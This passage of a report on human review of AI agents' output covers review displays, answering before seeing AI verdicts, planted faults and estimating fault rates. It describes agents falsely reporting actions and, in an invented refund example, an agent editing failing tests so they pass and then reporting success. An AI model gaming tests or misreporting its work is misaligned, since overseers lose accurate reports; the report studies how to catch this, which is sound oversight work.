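Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, did worst. But each display had its own three tasks, so the checklist's tasks may just have been easier.

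For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record, with links from each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used this display for half their tasks and the original one for the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old. When participants caught an error, it took them an average of 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271.

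The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two with the old display. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The confidence and time results are uncertain with so few people, but the catch rate gives no reason to think that the new display made oversight safer. Participants could also browse the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

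The check marks are a likely cause of the extra confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's record, so if the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark. Each mark was a verdict with reasoning attached, the combination that misled raters most in the DeepMind study.

Many participants relied heavily on the checked requirements. They also used the list of assumptions, but said it would help more in everyday work than it did in the study. They wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, and which other sources it could have used. "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong," one said, after explaining that there was no way to check whether the search was complete. A note that the agent found no price for children would have exposed the most common aquarium error immediately.

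### The agent's own account

The green check marks show why it is risky to build a display from an agent's own reports. Coding agents' closing reports leave out most of their actions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured how well a reader could infer those actions from the reports. They gave a language model only the closing report from each run and asked it which kinds of action the agent had taken. Its answers scored an average of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

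In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a report's length which sessions need a closer look.

About a third of the claims in the reports described a result, such as "the bug is fixed", instead of an action. These are the claims a reviewer most needs to check, and they are hard to match to a line in a log. Claims about actions could also be false, even in reports that read normally. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log showed only that it had looked at their status. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected earlier test runs and related files.

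Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that a display link each claimed result to the action that verified it, and mark any result that has no such action in the log. These marks would also make good flags, because each one identifies a specific claim that someone can check.

Departures from the agent's plan are less promising to flag. Across 2,646 sessions, how far an agent strayed from its plan had no detectable relation to whether developers later changed its code. Later changes are only a rough measure of faults, since developers also rewrite code that works. But an agent should change its approach when it finds that a file is missing, and if the display marked every departure in red, reviewers would learn to object to sensible behaviour.

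These findings limit the advice to hide sources. A reviewer can compare conflicting answers from two people or two models without knowing who wrote which. But when an agent's report conflicts with a log, the reviewer needs to know which is which, because the software recorded the log automatically while the agent chose what to report.

### A flag card for one divergence

In an invented example, an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug in its refunds. The agent reports, "Fixed the refund bug. All tests pass." The message looks fine and the tests do pass, but two of them failed at first, and the agent then changed the expected refund in both. An automated check flags the change because the old and new tests have different expected refunds for the same order.

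The reviewer first sees a card with the disagreement and the evidence.

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | A customer buys items for €40 and €60, uses a €20 voucher, then returns the €40 item. How much should the shop refund? |
| Version A | €40 |
| Version B | €32 |
| Evidence | Refund policy: "A voucher reduces the price of every item in proportion. We refund what the customer paid." (link to the full policy) |
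| Searched but not found | Any mention of vouchers in the agent's instructions |
| Answer | A, B, neither, or cannot tell, with the line that decided it |
| Time limit | Three minutes |

The voucher took 20% off the order, so the customer paid €32 for the returned item and version B is right. The reviewer can work this out without reading any code. After saving the answer, they see the rest.

| Part of the card | Content |
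|---|---|
| Where the versions came from | The original test expected €32. The agent changed it to €40. |
| Log | 10:14, 48 tests passed and 2 failed. 10:17, the agent edited the 2 failed tests. 10:18, all 50 tests passed. |
| Agent's report | "Fixed the refund bug. All tests pass." |
| Decision | Block the change, send it back, or let it through |

The first screen leaves out the agent's report because it would make the change look finished. It also leaves out who wrote each version, for the reason the security-fix experiment suggests, and the order of A and B is random. Neither screen has a risk score, an AI verdict or red text. On the second screen, the reviewer can revise the first answer, and the company keeps both. The company can then measure any bias by counting how often reviewers abandon a correct answer, or adopt a wrong one, after learning that it came from the agent.

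The "searched but not found" line shows the reviewer that the agent had no instruction that would justify €40. The card links to the full policy because whoever assembles the card, probably another AI model, may quote the wrong paragraph. If the policy has an exception for vouchers on the next page, the reviewer should be able to find it within the three minutes. A reviewer who can't should choose "cannot tell", which sends the card to someone who knows the refund rules.

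The question shouldn't reveal the author or the suspected answer, as "Did the agent wrongly change the test?" would. The two versions should also have the same format and roughly the same length, because a paragraph of explanation would look more thoroughly considered than a bare number. Some divergences don't need to be shown to a reviewer at all. For example, if the agent claimed, without running the tests, that they all passed, the company could run them itself.

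A reviewer focused on vouchers won't notice a fault in how the same change handles foreign currencies, so someone else has to look for such faults, preferably without seeing the flag first.

Nobody has tested this particular card, and its parts come from experiments on quite different tasks. Before relying on it, the company could prepare cards with known answers and add AI verdicts to a random half, including some wrong verdicts. It should then compare reviewers' accuracy separately for right and wrong verdicts, and repeat the comparison after they have had a few months' practice.

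## What keeps reviewers attentive?

Even with a good display, reviewers can approve items without thinking. To prevent that, a company can make reviewers answer before they see the AI's verdict, slow them down, plant known faults in the queue, add a second reviewer, shorten sessions, pay reviewers for the faults they find, or train them on the AI's typical mistakes. Answering first and planting faults have the most evidence behind them, but much of it comes from tasks in which people judged photographs of meals or looked for letters on a screen.

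### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick acceptance so that people think about a decision. Online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

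In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
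| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the three forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% accuracy instead of 72%). The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

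When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, it raised the share of their answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, that share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Later studies with language models have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people corrected an AI model's answers to questions about a company's staff policies. Forcing designs, such as having people write their own answer first, improved the text overall but didn't significantly reduce the damage from statements the model had made up. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text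 to it, even when the two conflicted. A review task that asks for a single verdict at least prevents reviewers from combining conflicting answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 US doctors used a diagnostic assistant based on GPT-4. Doctors who answered before consulting it scored 82% on average, and those who could use it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the second group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone had the highest average score, so deferring to it usually helped. These averages cover all cases, so they can't show whether answering first protected doctors when the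 AI was wrong.

The trial also exposed two practical problems. Six of the 43 doctors in the answer-first group didn't always follow the procedure. And although the AI was instructed to analyse the case first, it received the doctor's answer together with the case, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to echo that answer. (*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) deals with the same influence.) A company that wants two separate opinions should therefore keep the reviewer's answer from the AI checker until both have finished.

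People who have committed to an answer may hold on to it too firmly. Radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022) agreed with the AI less when they recorded a provisional reading first, but rarely revised it when the AI disagreed. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a small exploratory analysis found that the more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58). Keeping a confident answer would be sensible if confidence tracked accuracy, but it hardly did among programmers reviewing code. Participants in *Confirmation bias* (2025) did move towards a language model's answer after recording their own guess, and moved less when the model was wrong, but there was no evidence that they ended up more accurate than the model alone.

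The better argument for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is that the company keeps their independent judgement, even if they later give in to the AI, and can send any disagreement to someone else. This works only when the company can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has responded. Reviewers have to read a report to judge it, but they can do so before seeing an AI checker's verdict. They can also work out the right refund before seeing the agent's figure.

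### Committing to a method before the results

The same idea can apply to a whole project. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out 200 social-science studies using four datasets. In half of them, a person had to approve the research question before seeing any estimates, the causal method before seeing the final estimates, and then the decision to publish. Fixed code handled the data and calculations. In the other half, the AI wrote that code itself and nobody intervened. Three experts, who didn't know which group each study came from, found critical failures in 16% of the supervised studies and 72% of the others.

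Much of that gap may be due to the fixed code. A further 80 runs separated the two features, with 20 runs in each cell.

| Share of runs with a critical failure | Human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code in place, failures fell from seven to four when human decisions were added, a difference that could easily be chance. The scoring also favoured human decisions, because a person's refusal to publish a flawed study counted as a success and the unsupervised system had no way to refuse.

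Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long reviewers spent on each decision or what they looked at, and they didn't test whether different reviewers would have decided differently. Their result therefore can't show that committing early made anyone more attentive. In one of their examples, a person rejected a study of health insurance at the publication stage, with the results in full view, because the groups it compared had already been diverging before the insurance began.

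### Delays and required reasons

A forced delay is easy to add, but it gives reviewers nothing new to think about, and a 30-second wait on each of the 585 flagged items in the running example would add nearly five hours of reviewing a day. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a forced delay among the measures that failed to eliminate the extra misses when targets are rare. Software that tracked people's eyes and showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at didn't help either.

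A company can instead require reviewers to answer a question before approving. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say what would change if a step were different, and a third did both. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error.

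The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the researchers recommend that design. But the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, and no design clearly beat having no questions. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. That analysis reversed the raw results' ranking of the four groups, so one of the two may contain a coding mistake. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty drafts.

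Making outputs easier to check may work better than making approval harder. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Requiring a reason can also backfire. In "Bias in the Loop", people who had to supply a correction with every rejection rejected fewer figures.

### Planted threats in airport screening

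Seeded errors measure catch rates, and they may also keep reviewers expecting faults when real ones are rare. Airports plant threats using a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was planted. Becker and colleagues note that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

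Many countries require the system, but there is little public evidence of how it affects the detection of real threats. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways. Performance data are classified, and real bombs are so rare that even people with access to the data would have few cases to count.

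In Becker and colleagues' own experiments, students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in one display in ten. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays raised the share of real targets they found, with almost no false alarms. Spreading the planted targets throughout the session worked as well as putting them in one block in the middle.

The improvement didn't spread to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but the planted targets were all of one kind, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking suggested an explanation, since students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers planted most often but didn't inspect more of each display.

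Feedback mattered less than how often targets appeared. In the last experiment, planted targets raised detection of the commonly planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, and they helped even when students weren't told which targets were planted. Feedback seemed to matter more for the rarely planted letter, perhaps because it ensured that students noticed the ones they had missed.

If this carries over to AI review, reviewers at a company that plants only wrong figures will get good at finding wrong figures but may still miss a leaked password. The company should plant the rare, serious faults it most wants people to catch. It is harder to say how many to plant. In the first experiment, there were two planted targets for every real one, and the share of displays with a target rose from 10% to 25%. These experiments don't show whether planting far fewer, such as one in every 50 items, would help.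 Planting many faults has its own risk, because reviewers who expect more faults may also reject more sound items. The letter task was too easy to reveal this effect.

### Can reviewers spot the planted items?

Planted items are useful only if reviewers treat them like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a sample of projected images for visual artefacts and unrealistic scenes. They warn that such flaws could make threat image projection less effective. A screener who learns to recognise a badly inserted gun may keep scoring well without getting better at finding real ones.

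Reviewers of AI outputs might recognise a planted fault because it was added after the agent had finished, or because it is cruder than the mistakes the AI would make. A company can check for this by asking reviewers to guess which items were planted. It can also have a second team search for real faults that the first team missed. If the first team catches 90% of planted faults but only half of the real ones, the planted ones are either recognisable or too easy.

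The range of planted faults also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. Every AI reviewer missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may not share that weakness, but testing them only with altered numbers and names won't show whether they do.

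Experiments on people reviewing AI output have mostly used planted faults to measure attention. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command each, so the experiment didn't test whether regular planting would have kept them alert. The programmers in "Looks Fine to Me" caught more defects after seeing their results, but the study had no comparison group. A proper trial would plant faults for a random half of reviewers and compare how many *real* faults each half caught.

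Planting bugs also creates a safety risk because, unlike the bomb images that airports show screeners, the bugs are real code. The company needs a reliable way to remove a planted bug if the reviewer approves the change.

### Why two reviewers miss the same fault

If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults independently, only 16% of faults get past both. If both see the same AI verdict, their errors are no longer independent, even if they never speak to each other.

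Suppose an AI checker marks half the faulty items as faulty and the other half as sound. Reviewers who see its verdicts miss 10% of the faulty items it marked as faulty and 70% of those it marked as sound, so they still miss 40% overall.

| AI verdict on a faulty item | Share of faults | Each reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| "Sound" | 50% | 70% | 49% |
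| All faults | 100% | 40% | 25% |

The pair now misses a quarter of all faults, and the AI missed nearly all of those too. Adding a third reviewer who sees the verdict lowers the miss rate only to about 17%, so three reviewers who have seen the verdict do slightly worse than two who haven't.

In general, two reviewers both miss a fraction m² + v of the faults, where m is their average miss rate and v is the variance of that rate across faults. Here m² is 0.16 and v is 0.09, so both miss 25% of the faults. Hiding the AI's verdict removes one source of variance, but some faults are hard for everybody, so 16%, the rate with no variance, is a best case.

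Combining reviewers can help even when their mistakes are only partly independent. Of Litvak's AI reviewers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and the others together caught 22 of the 29 it missed. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and these also add up across reviewers. If either of two people can reject an item and each wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the pair can wrongly reject almost 10%.

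Evidence on pairing human reviewers is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, and another in which it didn't. Since a second reviewer doubles the hours, a company will probably want to reserve double review for items where a miss would do serious harm. Both reviewers should record their answers before seeing the AI's verdict or each other's.

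### Breaks, pay and training

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and rotating reviewers, including between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Both are easy to introduce and might help if tiredness caused the fall in catch rates during long permission-prompt sessions. If the testers had come to expect harmless commands, a break wouldn't necessarily change that.

Another suggestion is to give reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors. This would be very unreliable when applied to one person on one day. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors when fully rested still misses 40% of them, so the rule would often send alert people on a break. Pooling results from many reviewers by hour of the shift would give a better idea of when attention drops.

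Bonuses made no meaningful difference in "Bias in the Loop", and in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study they didn't stop raters from following the AI's wrong verdicts. Being watched may help slightly more. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, though they still missed more targets when targets were rare.

Paying reviewers for catching faults is hard to do fairly, because the company knows the right answer only for planted items and for faults that someone later confirms. Rewarding catches alone would also encourage reviewers to reject everything, and bonuses tied to planted items would give them a reason to learn what those items look like. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could reuse for performance reviews. They would rather remove volume targets and make sure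 that reviewers don't benefit from approving items. Their position paper doesn't test either measure, but paying reviewers by the number of items they approve gives them a reason to approve faulty ones.

General training also has a weak record. Twenty hours of instruction didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. Training on a particular AI system's known faults seems more promising, since reviewers learn what to test. It could also narrow their attention, as the planted letters did, so the list of faults needs regular updates from random audits.

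### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

All these remedies assume that reviewers know how to recognise a fault. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers may gradually lose that ability: "oversight degrades the overseer." People who supervise agents do less of the work themselves, so they get less practice at the reasoning they need to judge it. They base their approvals more on how fluent the explanations are. If developers then train the AI on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed output, which makes careless approval even more likely.

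The first part applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument to agents. Mitchell and colleagues support it with research on lost skills among users of automation, developers' accounts of losing familiarity with their own code, and a brain-recording study that found reduced connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise.

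The evidence supports a weaker claim than Mitchell and colleagues make. Reduced connectivity while someone writes with AI doesn't show that they have become worse at finding errors, and writing an essay is a different task from reviewing one. People's accounts of losing touch with the work may be accurate, but we can't tell from them how many more faults get through. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 17% of the scenarios of workplace AI risk involved workers who stop questioning or checking what an agent produces. The scenarios describe what might happen, so the figure doesn't measure how often it does. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential".

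The raters in the DeepMind study, however, became more accurate when working without help as they gained practice. Checking facts one at a time may exercise the relevant skill, while approving an agent's finished work may not. If so, the kind of task matters more than whether someone is overseeing AI. A few weeks of improvement at fact-checking can't rule out a slow decline among engineers who no longer write code.

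The usual remedy is to have people do some work without AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving people some tasks that an AI could do slightly more efficiently, and withdrawing AI support from junior staff as they become proficient. A reviewer who spends one day in ten on such work reviews 10% fewer items. Answering before seeing the AI's verdict provides a little of the same practice on every item and leaves a record of each person's unaided accuracy. A company could use that record to test the claim that skills erode. It would give reviewers comparable items with known answers every few months and compare their results with those of colleagues who still do the work themselves.

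## What can many small judgements show about a whole system?

Reviewers judge one item at a time, but a company deciding whether to keep using an AI system needs to judge the whole system. It can ask people who know the system for an overall verdict, or estimate the fault rate from a sample of reviewed items.

People's overall verdicts on a system depend on which outputs they happen to have seen. In the running example, 1% of all outputs are faulty, but 15% of the flagged ones are. Someone who reviews only flagged items could conclude that the system is wrong about one time in seven, while a manager who reads 20 random outputs a month will see no faults in most months. Even if both are honest and careful, their opinions are a poor way to find out how many faults there are, though they are useful for deciding how many the company can tolerate.

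### Why a pile of flags gives no fault rate

Every output has a chance of selection in a random sample, so the sample can represent outputs that nobody read. Statistical methods that correct AI labels with human ones need that chance to be known and above zero for every item, as *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) notes. In flag review, an unflagged output has no chance of selection.

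Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for how much can be concluded from the reviewed items alone. Suppose perfect reviewers read all 585 flagged outputs and find 90 faults. The overall fault rate could still be anywhere from 0.9%, if the other 9,415 outputs are all sound, to 95%, if they are all faulty. Reviewing the flagged items more carefully can't narrow that range. Flag counts are also a poor guide to trends, because a more sensitive screen will turn up more faults even if the AI system hasn't changed.

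Pinterest had a similar problem with user reports. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that many harms are under-reported, partly because some users are looking for the prohibited content. The company therefore samples what users see each day and estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across its policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

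Reviewing a sample of the records a filter excluded can show how much the filter misses. *TensorBound* (2026) looked for one kind of bug in a large collection of records about AI software. Its first filter kept 780 records, and people confirmed the bug in 264 of them. People also reviewed 600 of the excluded records and found four more cases, which implies that the filter missed about 45 cases overall and caught about 85%. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, sampling error alone makes anything from about 12 to 115 missed cases plausible, so the filter's catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

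### Three hundred clean items

A random audit that finds no faults doesn't show that the fault rate is zero. If the true rate is p, a sample of n independent items contains no faults with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 items in a sample are clean, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would occur less than one time in 20. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, also uses a sample with no matches to set a ceiling on the rate.

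This calculation assumes perfect reviewers. If they catch only 40% of faults, the 1% upper bound from the 300 approvals applies only to the rate of faults they would notice. The upper bound on the total fault rate is then 1% / 0.4, or 2.5%. The table shows how many items reviewers must pass, without rejecting any, to support a given claim. The hours assume five minutes per item.

| Claim about the fault rate | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers who catch 40% |
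|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 300 items (25 hours) | 750 items (63 hours) |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 items (250 hours) | 7,500 items (625 hours) |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 items (2,500 hours) | 75,000 items (6,250 hours) |

A random audit takes little reviewer time when faults are common. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs are faulty, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year, even if they never missed a fault.

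The catch rate is also an estimate, usually based on planted errors. Suppose reviewers catch 8 of 20. When a result depends on two estimates, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) recommends splitting the permitted 5% chance of being wrong, so each bound gets 2.5%. The ceiling on noticeable faults then rises to 1.2%, and the catch rate could be as low as 19%. Together, these bounds support only the claim that the fault rate is below about 6.4%. Here the company would learn more from planting extra errors than from reviewing more ordinary items.

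A company may also want separate bounds for different faults. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this for software that reads financial documents, where a wrong amount and a wrong currency are separate critical errors. It calculates that one bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean items. If the company wants 95% confidence in five such bounds at once, each can have only a 1% chance of being wrong, and the number of clean items rises to about 4,600.

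The items must also be independent. If 300 emails come from ten agent sessions, and an agent repeats its mistake throughout a session, the sample may contain little more information than ten independent items.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

When reviewers do reject some items, the share they reject mixes real faults with false alarms:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

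Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of a random sample and catch 60% of faults.

| False-alarm rate | Estimated true fault rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 6.8% |
| 2% | 5.2% |
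| 4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0% |

The same 5% could mean that the system is worse than it looks or that it has no faults. For rare faults, the false-alarm rate matters more than the catch rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 items known to be sound. Having an expert recheck every rejected item usually takes less work, adding only 50 checks in a sample of 1,000 with 50 rejections. If the expert removes nearly all the false alarms, the company can divide the number of confirmed faults by the reviewers' catch rate to estimate the total number of faults in the sample.

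The correction becomes unstable when reviewers can barely tell faulty items from sound ones, because it divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate when that difference is 0.58, and five points when it is 0.2.

A company should measure these rates again when it changes the AI model, because people's error rates may depend on which model wrote the answers, as an AI judge's can. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an AI judge's rates can be reused even when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the mistakes can also depend on which model wrote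 the answer. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Using one set of rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Random sampling can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others. In stratified sampling, the company divides the outputs into groups, samples each group at random, and weights each group's fault rate by that group's share of all outputs.

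Suppose perfect reviewers read all 585 flagged outputs and a random 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged ones. They find 90 faults in the flagged outputs and one in the unflagged sample.

| Group | Share of outputs | Observed fault rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.85% | 15.4% | 0.90 points |
| Unflagged | 94.15% | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| All outputs | 100% | | 0.99% |

Dividing the 91 faults by the 1,585 reviewed items would give 5.7%, almost six times too high. The weighted estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.4%. A simple random sample of 1,585 outputs would contain about 16 faults and give an interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. Stratifying therefore roughly halves the uncertainty for the same number of reviews.

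Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, which rises with the item's views and with a model's estimate of its risk. Analysts then reweight the results so that an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. A badly calibrated risk model therefore makes the overall estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Badly chosen groups or quotas can make an estimate worse than one from a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of an AI model's answers to 8,000 test questions, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 reviews shared equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points. A simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points. Equal shares did worse because most answers were in one or two large groups, which received too few reviews. When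 each group's share of the reviews matched its size, the error fell to 2.46 points.

Using an AI judge's confidence to decide which outputs people review is also risky. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 19 question-answering systems whose outputs people had already labelled in full. Sending more reviews to the groups where the judge's scores implied more uncertainty halved the squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. In the second case, the judge's scores implied near certainty that one group of answers was good, so that group's quota fell from 25 reviews to five, even though people had rejected 23% of its answers.

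Liu and colleagues recommend starting with groups based on AI scores and reviewing each in proportion to its size. When faults are rare, a company has reason to review a larger share of the flagged pile. In the running example, that pile would get only 6% of reviews under proportional shares, but about 40% under the split that gives the most precise estimate.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many AI judgements with a few human ones. The AI judges everything, people judge a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the AI's overall figure:

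estimate = AI's rate on all items + (human rate − AI's rate) on the sampled items

Suppose an AI checker rejects 12% of 10,000 reports for containing an unsupported statement. People check a random 400 of the reports and reject 40 (10%), while the AI rejects 52 of the same 400 (13%). The AI's rate is three points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the full set is 12% minus three points, or 9%. This is lower than the human figure of 10% because the AI happened to reject a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

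If the AI and the people disagree on 20 of the 400 reports, the 95% interval is about 9% ± 2.3 points. The 400 human reviews alone would give 10% ± 2.9 points, and it would take about 675 human reviews to get an interval as narrow as the first. The interval is valid even if the AI is badly biased, because a poor AI makes the correction larger and less certain.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on comparisons of machine translation systems. Intervals from one AI judge alone were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the human correction, the intervals contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

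When the AI judges far more items than people do, the share of human reviews it saves is roughly the square of the correlation between AI and human scores. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81%, and one of 0.5 saves 25%. For rare faults, the correlation can be low even when the AI seems good. The screen in the running example has a correlation of 0.36 because most of its flags are false, so it would save only about 13% of reviews. Dividing the items into flagged and unflagged groups, and reviewing a larger share of the flagged group, saves much more.

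The two methods also use much of the same information. After Liu and colleagues sorted outputs into ten groups by AI score, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that a popular version of the correction is less accurate than human labels alone when the sample is too small given the correlation. For normally distributed scores, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), or 0.2 for 27 human labels.

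Choi and colleagues had less success with the older correction, which uses human labels to measure an AI judge's error rates. Of 56 pairings of an AI model with an AI judge, only six required fewer human labels than a plain random audit, and none did on a second test with images. One judge judged 84% of answers correctly but accepted so many wrong ones that using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

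### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human answer as the truth unless someone corrects that answer as well. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated what happens when the human answers contain errors. Each simulation had 50,000 items with AI scores, and two fallible people labelled a random 10%. Some items were hard for everyone, so they often made the same mistakes.

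The researchers corrected the AI scores using the two people's majority label. The resulting 95% intervals for the share of positive items contained the true share 82% of the time in the easiest setting, 57% in a realistic one and 43% in the hardest. The intervals never contained the right answer to a more detailed question: how strongly the true label depended on another feature of the item. A company might ask this kind of question to find out whether faults are more common in longer reports.

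Having an expert settle a random subset of the human-labelled items brought coverage back to about 95%. In the realistic setting, the new intervals for the share of positive items were about two and a half times as wide as the misleading ones. The expert can concentrate on items where reviewers disagree but must also see some where they agree, since reviewers may have made the same mistake. Any bias in the expert's judgements will also bias the estimate.

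Choi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one human label per item generally can't determine the true rate, however many items they review.

### What a fault rate leaves out

Even a precise fault rate covers only faults that a reviewer could recognise in a single item, and it applies only to the conditions that produced the sample. Four kinds of problem need additional checks.

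| What item checks can miss | Example | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spread over many harmless steps | An agent copies a customer database a few records at a time | Review whole sessions and compare totals across them |
| Faults that need rare conditions | Refunds go wrong only when an order uses two currencies | Create the condition on purpose |
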